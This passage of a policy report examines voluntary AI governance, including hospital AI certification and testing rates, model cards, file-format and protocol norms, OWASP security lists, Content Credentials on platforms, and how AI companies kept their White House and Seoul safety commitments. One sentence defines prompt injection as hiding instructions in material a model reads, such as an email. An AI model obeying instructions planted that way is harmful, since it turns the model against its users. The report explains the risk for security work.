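The Joint Commission's certification covers five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and evaluating AI, and transparency and training. Any healthcare organisation can apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certification doesn't assess the AI products themselves or whether a hospital has chosen an appropriate use for AI, as Hooper Lundy & Bookman point out.

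The review goes further than checking policy documents. Joel Klein, the chief digital officer of Hackensack Meridian Health, described it in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked a tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data the network had used to evaluate it and how staff had rated its risk. The assessor then asked the tool's intended users whether and how they used it. One emergency nurse said she treated its output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

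The Joint Commission calls this method a tracer and has long used it in ordinary hospital inspections. Like the stricter check on chemical distributors, it looks at what people actually do. A tracer can find problems that a questionnaire would miss, though Klein has an interest in presenting the review as rigorous. The hypothetical hospital that had tested only one of its twelve AI tools would probably do badly, because an assessor who picked a tool at random would have an 11 in 12 chance of choosing an untested one.

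Tracers are much worse at finding a single bad tool. If the hospital had tested all but one of its twelve tools, an assessor who traced three would miss the untested one three times out of four. And if a department had started using a tool without telling anyone, the tool wouldn't be in the inventory the assessor picks from.

A hospital could also do everything the certification requires and keep a mediocre tool. Suppose it tests a sepsis model, finds that it misses half of cases, records the result and decides that some warning is better than none. An assessor could see that the hospital had evaluated the model and considered the risk, but the certification sets no minimum performance for the model. The decision might be right if doctors know the model's limits and don't take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

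A hospital that loses its AI certificate, or never applies for one, faces little penalty because it can still bill Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Losing ordinary accreditation is more serious. Medicare pays only hospitals that meet federal safety conditions, and most hospitals show that they do through accreditation by the Joint Commission or a similar body, so a hospital that loses this accreditation puts its Medicare payments at risk.

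### Who has signed up

When the Joint Commission and CHAI announced their partnership, they hoped to spread good practice to more than 80 per cent of American healthcare organisations. Uptake of the certification appears very small so far. If any networks have followed Hackensack Meridian, they have attracted little attention. The certification was six months old in early December, and hospitals may need longer to prepare, so low uptake is not yet evidence of a lack of interest.

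Hackensack Meridian is also the kind of organisation that least needed outside encouragement to govern its AI. It is New Jersey's largest health network and had been refining its AI governance for years, according to *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026). Klein said much the same. If the other early applicants are similar, any comparison with uncertified hospitals will have to account for which hospitals chose to join, as in the chemical industry.

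*URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that URAC, a healthcare accreditor that competes with the Joint Commission, gave its first three AI accreditations in August 2026 to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. Competition might lead to better standards, or it might let organisations look for the easiest one. Insurers and patients who see two different AI accreditations will have trouble telling which was harder to earn.

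### How many hospitals test their tools

The best national figures on local testing come from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospitals' information technology. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes an analysis led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, which used 2023 responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, mostly to forecast how inpatients would fare. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

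In the 2024 survey, the figures were 82 per cent for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias. Most of this apparent increase comes from a change in what analysts counted. The 2024 figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, whereas the 2023 figures are close to the share that had tested most or all of them. The improvement is smaller when both years are counted the same way.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that reported local testing | 2023 | 2024 |
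|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |

Almost no additional hospitals had started testing, but those that tested were covering more of their models, which is still worthwhile progress for one year. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives lower figures from the same 2024 survey: 65.6 per cent of hospitals tested most or all models for accuracy and 52.9 per cent for bias. Its count also includes hospitals that used predictive models outside their electronic records.

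All of these figures are self-reported. The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated, but not how well they had evaluated them or what they did when a model performed badly. In 2024, 15 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether they had tested it for accuracy, and 21 per cent didn't know whether they had tested it for bias.

### The gap between rich and poor hospitals

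The gap in testing between hospitals that belong to a larger system and independent hospitals widened between 2023 and 2024. The share testing most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66 to 76 per cent among hospitals in systems and fell from 44 to 41 per cent among independent hospitals. Independent hospitals were much less likely to use predictive AI (37 per cent did in 2024, compared with 86 per cent of hospitals in systems), so fewer of their patients were exposed to untested models.

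Healthcare Dive reported that, in the 2023 data, hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins or built their own models. Nong pointed out that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may suit a population quite different from their own patients. These hospitals therefore had more reason to test their models but were less likely to do so. Hospitals also tested billing models less often than inpatient models, perhaps because they thought billing models were less risky, although patients have raised concerns about AI in billing.

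According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip testing because it costs money and takes technical skill, because nobody pays them to do it, and because some may underestimate the harm or think that testing isn't required. A voluntary code can help correct these misconceptions, but it can't do much for a hospital that has no data analyst.

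Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission wants its certification to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. But a small hospital may not be able to test a tool properly even if it has the money. Suppose it treats 20 patients with sepsis in a year and its model catches 14 of them, or 70 per cent. With so few patients, the model's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, so the hospital can't tell whether the model is good or bad. Fifty similar hospitals could estimate this rate quite precisely by pooling their results, and a consortium with thousands of members is well placed to organise this.

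### Why the rise in testing has no clear author

The joint guidance from CHAI and the Joint Commission could not have caused the improvement, because hospitals answered the 2024 survey between April and September of that year. The guidance came out a year later and the certification almost two years later. CHAI had been working with hospitals before then and may have encouraged some of them to test their AI tools, but many other things may have done so too.

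The US health department issued a rule requiring developers of certified health software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools. Another federal rule, published in May 2024, required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use for patient care. A hospital that began testing for bias that summer may have been preparing to comply with the law.

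The supplier of a hospital's electronic records seems to have mattered even more. The share of hospitals testing most or all models for accuracy rose from 69 to 80 per cent among the leading supplier's customers, but went from 53 to 52 per cent among other suppliers' customers. The leading supplier may have made testing easier, or its customers may be larger hospitals with more staff. A general change in professional opinion should have affected the other hospitals too. The two surveys also had somewhat different respondents, since 58 per cent of hospitals answered in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2024.

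Generative AI has made governance more urgent. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5 per cent of hospitals had generative AI built into their electronic records in 2024, and another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year. Hospitals that consistently tested their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after deployment were often still planning to add generative AI, while some less careful hospitals already had it. The study's figures imply that nearly a quarter of hospitals using both kinds of AI did none of these three checks for most of their predictive models. Generative AI is also harder to test, because a hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with what happened to the patient, but someone has to read a discharge letter to find the many kinds of error it can contain.

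### What accreditation has done for patients

Nobody yet knows whether the AI certification makes patients safer. The closest evidence concerns ordinary hospital accreditation, which the Joint Commission has offered since the 1950s.

Lam and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by state agencies. The study covered 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over, admitted for any of 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery. Among medical patients, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at state-inspected ones, a difference that didn't meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Among surgical patients, the death rate was 2.4 per cent in both groups. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were slightly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days (22.4 against 23.2 per cent), but patients rated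 the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those with other accreditors.

Ashish Jha, a co-author of the study, said that large, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, so people expected them to have better results. He said it "really makes you worry" that accreditation made so little difference (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018).

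The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini replied in the American College of Surgeons' magazine that the hospitals were too different to compare (Pellegrini, 2019, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*). He noted that 93 per cent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital, while the Joint Commission's group included 216. Teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing data that Lam and colleagues used didn't record how severely ill each patient was. Four of the six operations are also rare in small hospitals, so the surgical result came almost entirely from hip replacements.

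These are good objections, but they also count against Pellegrini's own argument that the 0.4-point difference in deaths, applied to more than 3 million patients, meant 12,000 fewer deaths at hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation. If the two groups are too different to compare, the difference in deaths can't show that accreditation saved those lives. Sicker patients would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are, and greater wealth would make them look better, so it isn't clear which way the study errs.

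Both groups also had an inspector, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen without inspections. It more usefully suggests that private inspectors working to their own profession's standards did about as well as the state. This fits the idea that practitioners can do much of the inspecting, at least where the law requires inspections.

Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, studied only hospitals with at least 250 beds to avoid the problem of size. The study compared 946 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by a competitor, DNV. The groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, which were lower at the Joint Commission's hospitals. With 24 comparisons, about one will usually look significant by chance. DNV visits every year and the Joint Commission about every three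 years, so more frequent visits brought no obvious benefit, though the study did not adjust for other differences between the hospitals.

The wider literature is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covered 24 studies of accreditation and patients' outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found none and no study found overall harm. Some of the favourable studies found fewer deaths in hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards than in hospitals that didn't. This doesn't show that the standards caused the difference, because a well-run hospital is likely to have both good compliance and good results.

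A cleverer approach compares each hospital with itself. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* covered Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared patients who arrived during the week of a surprise Joint Commission inspection with those who arrived in the three weeks before or after. Within 30 days, 7.03 per cent of the inspection-week patients had died, against 7.21 per cent of the others. The effect was small and disappeared after the inspectors left. Each hospital's size, wealth and accreditation were the same in both periods, so the most likely explanation is that staff took more care while inspectors were in the building.

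If AI certification works the same way, staff may watch their tools more closely during a review and then relax. Continuous monitoring would help more than an occasional review, but only if someone looks at the results.

### Radiology's programme

Radiologists are trying to build that kind of monitoring. The American College of Radiology, which published guidance on local testing earlier in 2026, also runs a registry called Assess-AI. It collects the output of imaging AI from participating facilities and compares it with radiologists' reports, so a facility can see whether a tool is getting worse and how it performs elsewhere. Small hospitals with few cases of their own have the most to gain.

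When an AI tool disagrees with a radiologist, the radiologist may be the one who is wrong. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first may also be inclined to agree with it, which would make the tool look better than it is. Still, a registry of this kind records how tools perform in everyday use, and most hospital AI has nothing comparable. For example, no second professional routinely writes an independent version of every discharge letter to compare with the AI's.

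In December 2026 the college announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. According to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026), the programme will evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor their tools, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. The college began a voluntary accreditation programme for mammography facilities in 1987, and in 1992 Congress passed a law that made accreditation compulsory. Assessors in that programme examine a facility's X-ray images and radiation doses as well as its procedures. The AI programme could similarly use registry data to check how well each facility's tools perform.

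Voluntary governance is unusually easy to start in radiology. Radiology's AI tools analyse images, so most are medical devices that the FDA has already reviewed, and their output can be checked against radiologists' written readings. The legal gap is wider for tools that write notes, draft letters and process bills, and no specialty society has an equivalent registry for them.

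## Technical norms made by software practitioners

Hospitals mostly try to improve their use of AI through committees, inspections and certificates. Software practitioners can also build a rule into a file format or tool, so that people who use it follow the rule without having to pledge to do so.

AI developers used to share trained models mainly as "pickle" files, a general Python format that can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opens the file. Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, created an alternative called safetensors, which stores only the model's numbers and a description of them. Safetensors also loads faster, and Hugging Face made it the default in its main software library. By 2026 it was one of the dominant technologies among the 2.9 million models catalogued in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan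 and Rahman, 2026).

Most developers who use safetensors, a file format for AI models, probably didn't choose it to protect other people. They got faster loading and had no reason to change the default. Their choice still protects people who download their models, because a safetensors file can't run code when someone opens it, whether or not its author cares about security. It's hard to say how many attacks this has prevented, and attackers can still upload models in the old format.

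Other norms spread because products can't work together without them. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI models to outside tools such as calendars and databases. If ten AI applications each need a separate connector for each of 100 tools, developers have to write 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, so developers write 110 implementations instead. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, adopted MCP within months.

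MCP's first version had no standard way to check who was allowed to use a tool. Its designers added one in March 2025 but made it optional. The need to connect their products gave developers a reason to adopt the protocol, but that reason did not extend to its security features, because products could connect without the check.

### What developers leave out of model cards

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it is likely to fail. Researchers led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed the idea in 2019. The platform Hugging Face encourages developers to write a card and displays it on the model's page.

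By October 2022 developers had written cards for about 43 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, and those models accounted for 90 per cent of downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 32,111 cards. About 74 per cent had a section on training, but only 17 per cent had one on limitations and 15 per cent had one on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39 per cent covered limitations and 47 per cent covered evaluation. Even in these cards, most limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model wasn't meant for commercial products, and such disclaimers protect the developer at least as much as the user.

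Only 2 per cent of model cards had a section on environmental impact. About 85 per cent of those sections came from tools that train a model and write part of its card automatically. Few developers would write this section unprompted, since it does not benefit them, but some published it when a tool wrote it for them.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models with little or no documentation. One of the team wrote a card of about 600 words for each model, which took 40 minutes on average. They compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models. For one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. For the other 26, downloads rose by about 2 per cent, the same as in the comparison group.

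Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But the holiday came within about three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the batches differed. With so few models, the 29 per cent may be partly due to chance. Downloads are also a poor measure of safety, because a good limitations section should persuade some people not to use the model.

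Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found them for 67 per cent of 1.86 million models, though half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. When developers adapt someone else's model, their cards tend to be shorter than the original's and to rely more on templates or automatically generated text. That is worrying because further training can change a model's behaviour, so users can't assume that the original warnings still cover everything.

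It is less clear whether cards have become more candid. Erfan and colleagues ran an automated tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found limitations recorded for 16.7 per cent and safety risks for 9.8 per cent. The tool evidently misses some information, because it found no statement of intended use for any model. Closer reading gives higher figures. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 of 100 cards mentioned uses the model wasn't suitable for. Both samples are small, and the first includes only popular models. Together, the studies give little sign that the typical developer says more about a model's weaknesses than in 2022.

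Developers tend to fill in the sections that benefit them. *Learning From the Best* found that popular models tended to have longer cards with code samples and links. A code sample helps people start using the model, which makes its developer better known. A useful limitations section might take the developer a day of testing and save 50 users an hour each, but the developer gets none of that time back and may lose some users.

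No one routinely checks the claims in model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what models achieved in independent use. Language models can now draft the cards, as *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes. This should leave fewer sections blank, but the drafts can't include failures that nobody has looked for.

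### Security guidance for AI applications and agents

Security guidance is more likely to benefit the company that adopts it, because a company that builds an insecure AI assistant may be the first to be harmed by it. The best-known guidance comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose volunteers have published lists of the worst risks in web software since 2003. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. A separate list covers agents, which can do more damage because they take actions as well as write text.

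Anyone can use the lists for free, so a company does not have to write its own. Security teams use them to design protections and plan test attacks, according to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). The lists can also determine what an audit covers. The report finds them too narrow to give a full picture of the threats and hard to turn into specific protections. OWASP's older guidance on web software also entered contracts, because earlier versions of the payment card standard referred developers to it as an example of current best practice.

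The people who run the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications have tested it against real incidents. About 29 practitioners scored the candidate risks by importance, according to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026). Lambros and Wilson then collected 7,714 reports of security flaws and AI harms from public databases and used three language models to sort them into categories, which left 6,639 usable reports. After correcting for sorting errors, they ranked the risks by frequency.

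The two rankings agreed only weakly. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.20, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the range of uncertainty included 0. OWASP's 2026 list combines the two rankings, giving three-quarters of the weight to the experts' scores and one-quarter to the incidents.

The experts may still be right despite the weak agreement, because public databases contain only what someone found and reported, and a rare attack can be more serious than a common one. The language models also sorted reports unreliably for some risks. In the worst category, only 13 per cent of the reports they put there belonged. Still, a security team has little reason to treat a risk ranked fourth differently from one ranked seventh, because the list depends mainly on the judgement of about 29 people.

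Lambros and Wilson didn't test whether companies that use the OWASP list have fewer incidents, and published evidence on this is hard to find. Researchers could start with an experiment like the one on the ACM code of ethics. They could ask developers to build the same AI assistant, give half of them the list, and have testers attack the results without knowing which developers had it. This would measure how secure the software was, not just what developers said they would do.

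The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry consortium that launched in July 2024. A year later it had more than 45 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025). People from Google and Cisco co-chair its governing board, and people from IBM and Anthropic co-chair its technical committee. CoSAI (2026) has published guidance on securing Model Context Protocol (MCP) connections, dividing responsibility for AI security between organisations, and signing model files so that recipients can check that nobody has altered them.

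Some of those who write this guidance also sell protection against the risks it describes. When Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, announced that it was joining the governing board, it told customers that the standards they would soon adopt were taking shape in "working groups most CISOs [chief information security officers] have never heard of". Vendors see many attacks and know the subject well, but they have a reason to recommend the kind of protection they sell. Independent evidence about which measures prevent incidents would make it much easier to tell good advice from marketing.

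A company can also have its whole approach to AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard published in December 2023. The standard requires policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for correcting problems, but it sets no limit on how often a company's models may fail. Companies have a commercial reason to get the certificate if customers ask for it.

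The effect of ISO/IEC 42001 is unknown. The closest comparison is ISO 14001, the environmental standard, which has much the same structure and brought only small benefits, so it would be unwise to assume a large effect.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials, which are meant mainly to help viewers, are signed records attached to image, video or sound files that show how the files were made. For example, an AI image generator writes a record that AI made the picture, calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs the result with a secret key. Other software can then check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint. If someone has changed the picture since, the fingerprints won't match.

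Valid credentials don't show that a picture is truthful, since a photograph of a staged scene can carry them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard's fingerprint doesn't cover some parts of a file, and that some of the standard's promoters have overstated what it can do. The credentials are easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy them and most platforms remove them on upload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes them as evidence "when present and silent when absent".

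The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the start-up Truepic founded in 2021. It has been very successful at attracting members. In February 2026 C2PA reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026.

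Several tests have checked what platforms do with the credentials. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

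In October 2025, the online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33 per cent). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok and X in September. They also uploaded the eight videos in that set to YouTube.

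| Share of AI uploads that the platform labelled | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |

The two tests used different files, and the September test was small, so the exact changes between them don't mean much. Instagram does seem to have improved, because in September it labelled all five files from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used in March. Progress elsewhere was uneven. YouTube, for example, labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed an OpenAI video in September.

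Missing credentials explain only a few of the failures. In September the platforms failed to label 23 of 59 uploads, and 18 of those 23 carried a machine-readable signal that AI had made them. Most platforms still removed most of the original signals, so someone who downloaded a video would usually repost it elsewhere without them.

Part of the problem is that companies write and read the signals differently. According to IPTC, a news industry standards body that examined Indicator's March results, Meta marked its AI images with an older kind of metadata. Instagram read that metadata but apparently ignored C2PA's records, while LinkedIn read C2PA's records but apparently not the older metadata. Pinterest looked for both but recognised C2PA records only from OpenAI, because Google's were more complex.

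Developers usually fix mismatches like these quickly when they break a product. If an AI application can't connect to a calendar through MCP, users complain and the developer loses business. But when a platform fails to read a credential, the video plays normally and the viewer doesn't know that a label is missing. Nobody blocks files that fail the check, as browsers do with websites whose certificates are invalid. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) defines C2PA's certification programme as covering the software that creates and checks credentials and the bodies that issue certificates. A platform can therefore sit on C2PA's steering committee without showing its users any labels.

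Companies that add credentials have different incentives from platforms that keep and display them. Camera makers and Adobe have customers who want to prove that a picture is their own work, so adding credentials can help sell their products. Leica released the first consumer camera with credentials in 2023. Keeping and displaying them mainly helps viewers and may hurt the platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content that had an AI label.

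Platforms also have a legitimate reason to remove metadata, which can reveal who took a picture and where. Masnick (2026) recounts an example from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. She gave her name and email address when she installed her editing software, which uses Content Credentials, so the file might identify her. A platform could reduce this risk by deleting personal details and keeping the statement that AI made a file, but it would then have to sign a new record itself.

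Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required companies to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, with four more months for systems already on the market. Under EU law, the largest platforms are also expected to reduce serious risks from what they carry, and the law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this. Because these rules changed the incentives, the better results in September can't be credited to the voluntary standard alone.

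Platforms labelled deepfakes in ordinary posts less often than the test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 400 of the posts they found. They identified 43 realistic deepfakes, of which 14 had a platform label. Some creators had probably removed the signals or used tools that don't add any. Better handling of credentials by the platforms would do little to get these creators' posts labelled, and they include the people most determined to deceive.

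Labels may not reduce deception even when they appear. Some of the experiments that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that labels help people recognise AI-generated content. Others found that labels made people doubt true claims or believe misleading AI content more readily when it had no label. The last effect is a particular danger while labelling is patchy. If viewers expect a label on every AI video, a platform that labels six in ten could make the other four more convincing.

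## Whether AI companies keep their joint promises

Several of the companies behind Content Credentials had already promised the US government that they would help people recognise AI-made content. This promise was one of eight commitments on AI safety that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

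In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

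The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13 per cent.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
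| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Keep model weights secure | 17% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The bottom score, for weight security, is uncertain. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but their detailed table gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent.

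### One indicator up close

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies therefore promised, among other things, to give access to the weights only to employees "whose job function requires it". To earn the point for this, a company had to state publicly that it restricted access to the weights. Rules about access to data or code didn't count.

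Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got the point, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic had said it was protecting its weights by introducing controls that require two people to act together, and this earned it the point for a related indicator. Its safety policy also discussed tools for managing access, but Wang and colleagues found that it didn't specifically say these tools restricted access to weights. Anthropic probably missed the point because of how it worded the policy, since it would be surprising if the company let any employee copy its most valuable asset.

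The study's central limit is that it scores companies on what they disclose, although only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven but published no evidence would score zero on them. It might have a good reason not to publish, since a detailed account of its security could help a thief. The 17 per cent average therefore shows only that the public usually can't tell whether companies protect their weights.

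Scores can also overstate how well companies keep their promises. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, then a leading model, into a single week. A whistleblower said that staff had "planned the launch after-party" before knowing whether the model was safe. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

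### Did signing early make companies more careful?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The extra two months can't explain much of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments.

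The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* observed that the companies would be testing their models before release anyway. A year after the deal, MIT Technology Review found more red-teaming and watermarking, but the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* said it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed.

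The early group's lead also comes entirely from six of its seven members, all of which belong to the Frontier Model Forum and which averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day but scored 37 per cent, below the September group's average. Inflection was not a typical company, however, because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff by the time of the scoring. A company's resources and type of business probably matter more than when it signed. Forum membership may also have helped, since the forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments, and several companies earned points for sharing information largely because they were members.

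The more careful companies seem to have signed first, the reverse of what happened with Responsible Care, and this makes the promise look more useful than it might have been. To separate the promise's effect from differences between the companies, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or scores for developers that never signed, such as xAI, and the study has neither. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they have done differently.

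### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise that is much easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later.

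*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by the research non-profit METR, shows that ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, as had two of the four later signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released theirs before the Seoul commitments, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so the commitments did not prompt those three. Naver and Magic published theirs during 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 followed in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and xAI published a draft.

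That rush is better evidence of a promise changing behaviour than anything in the White House study, because companies working at their own pace would be unlikely to finish in the same fortnight. Most of the companies produced the document they had promised, though the rush doesn't show that they became more careful.

The other six original signatories did not. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that METR counted. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

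Publishing a framework is also much easier than writing one that constrains the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

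The companies scored lowest on some of the specific promises they had made in Seoul. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often set thresholds using words such as "severe", with no measurable condition, and in many frameworks they wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

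### When a promise becomes expensive

Some companies have since weakened their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic's retreat, which it blamed on competition, is the best documented.

Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic had to introduce stronger safeguards once a model reached certain abilities, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If it couldn't, it would pause. In May 2025 it activated the first set of these safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) writes that the policy had led it to develop better filters, and that it could afford these safeguards without outside help. If so, this is a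 success for a voluntary rule, although the evidence comes from the company.

The next levels would have been much harder. They might have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft by governments, which the company doubted it could do alone. The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high.

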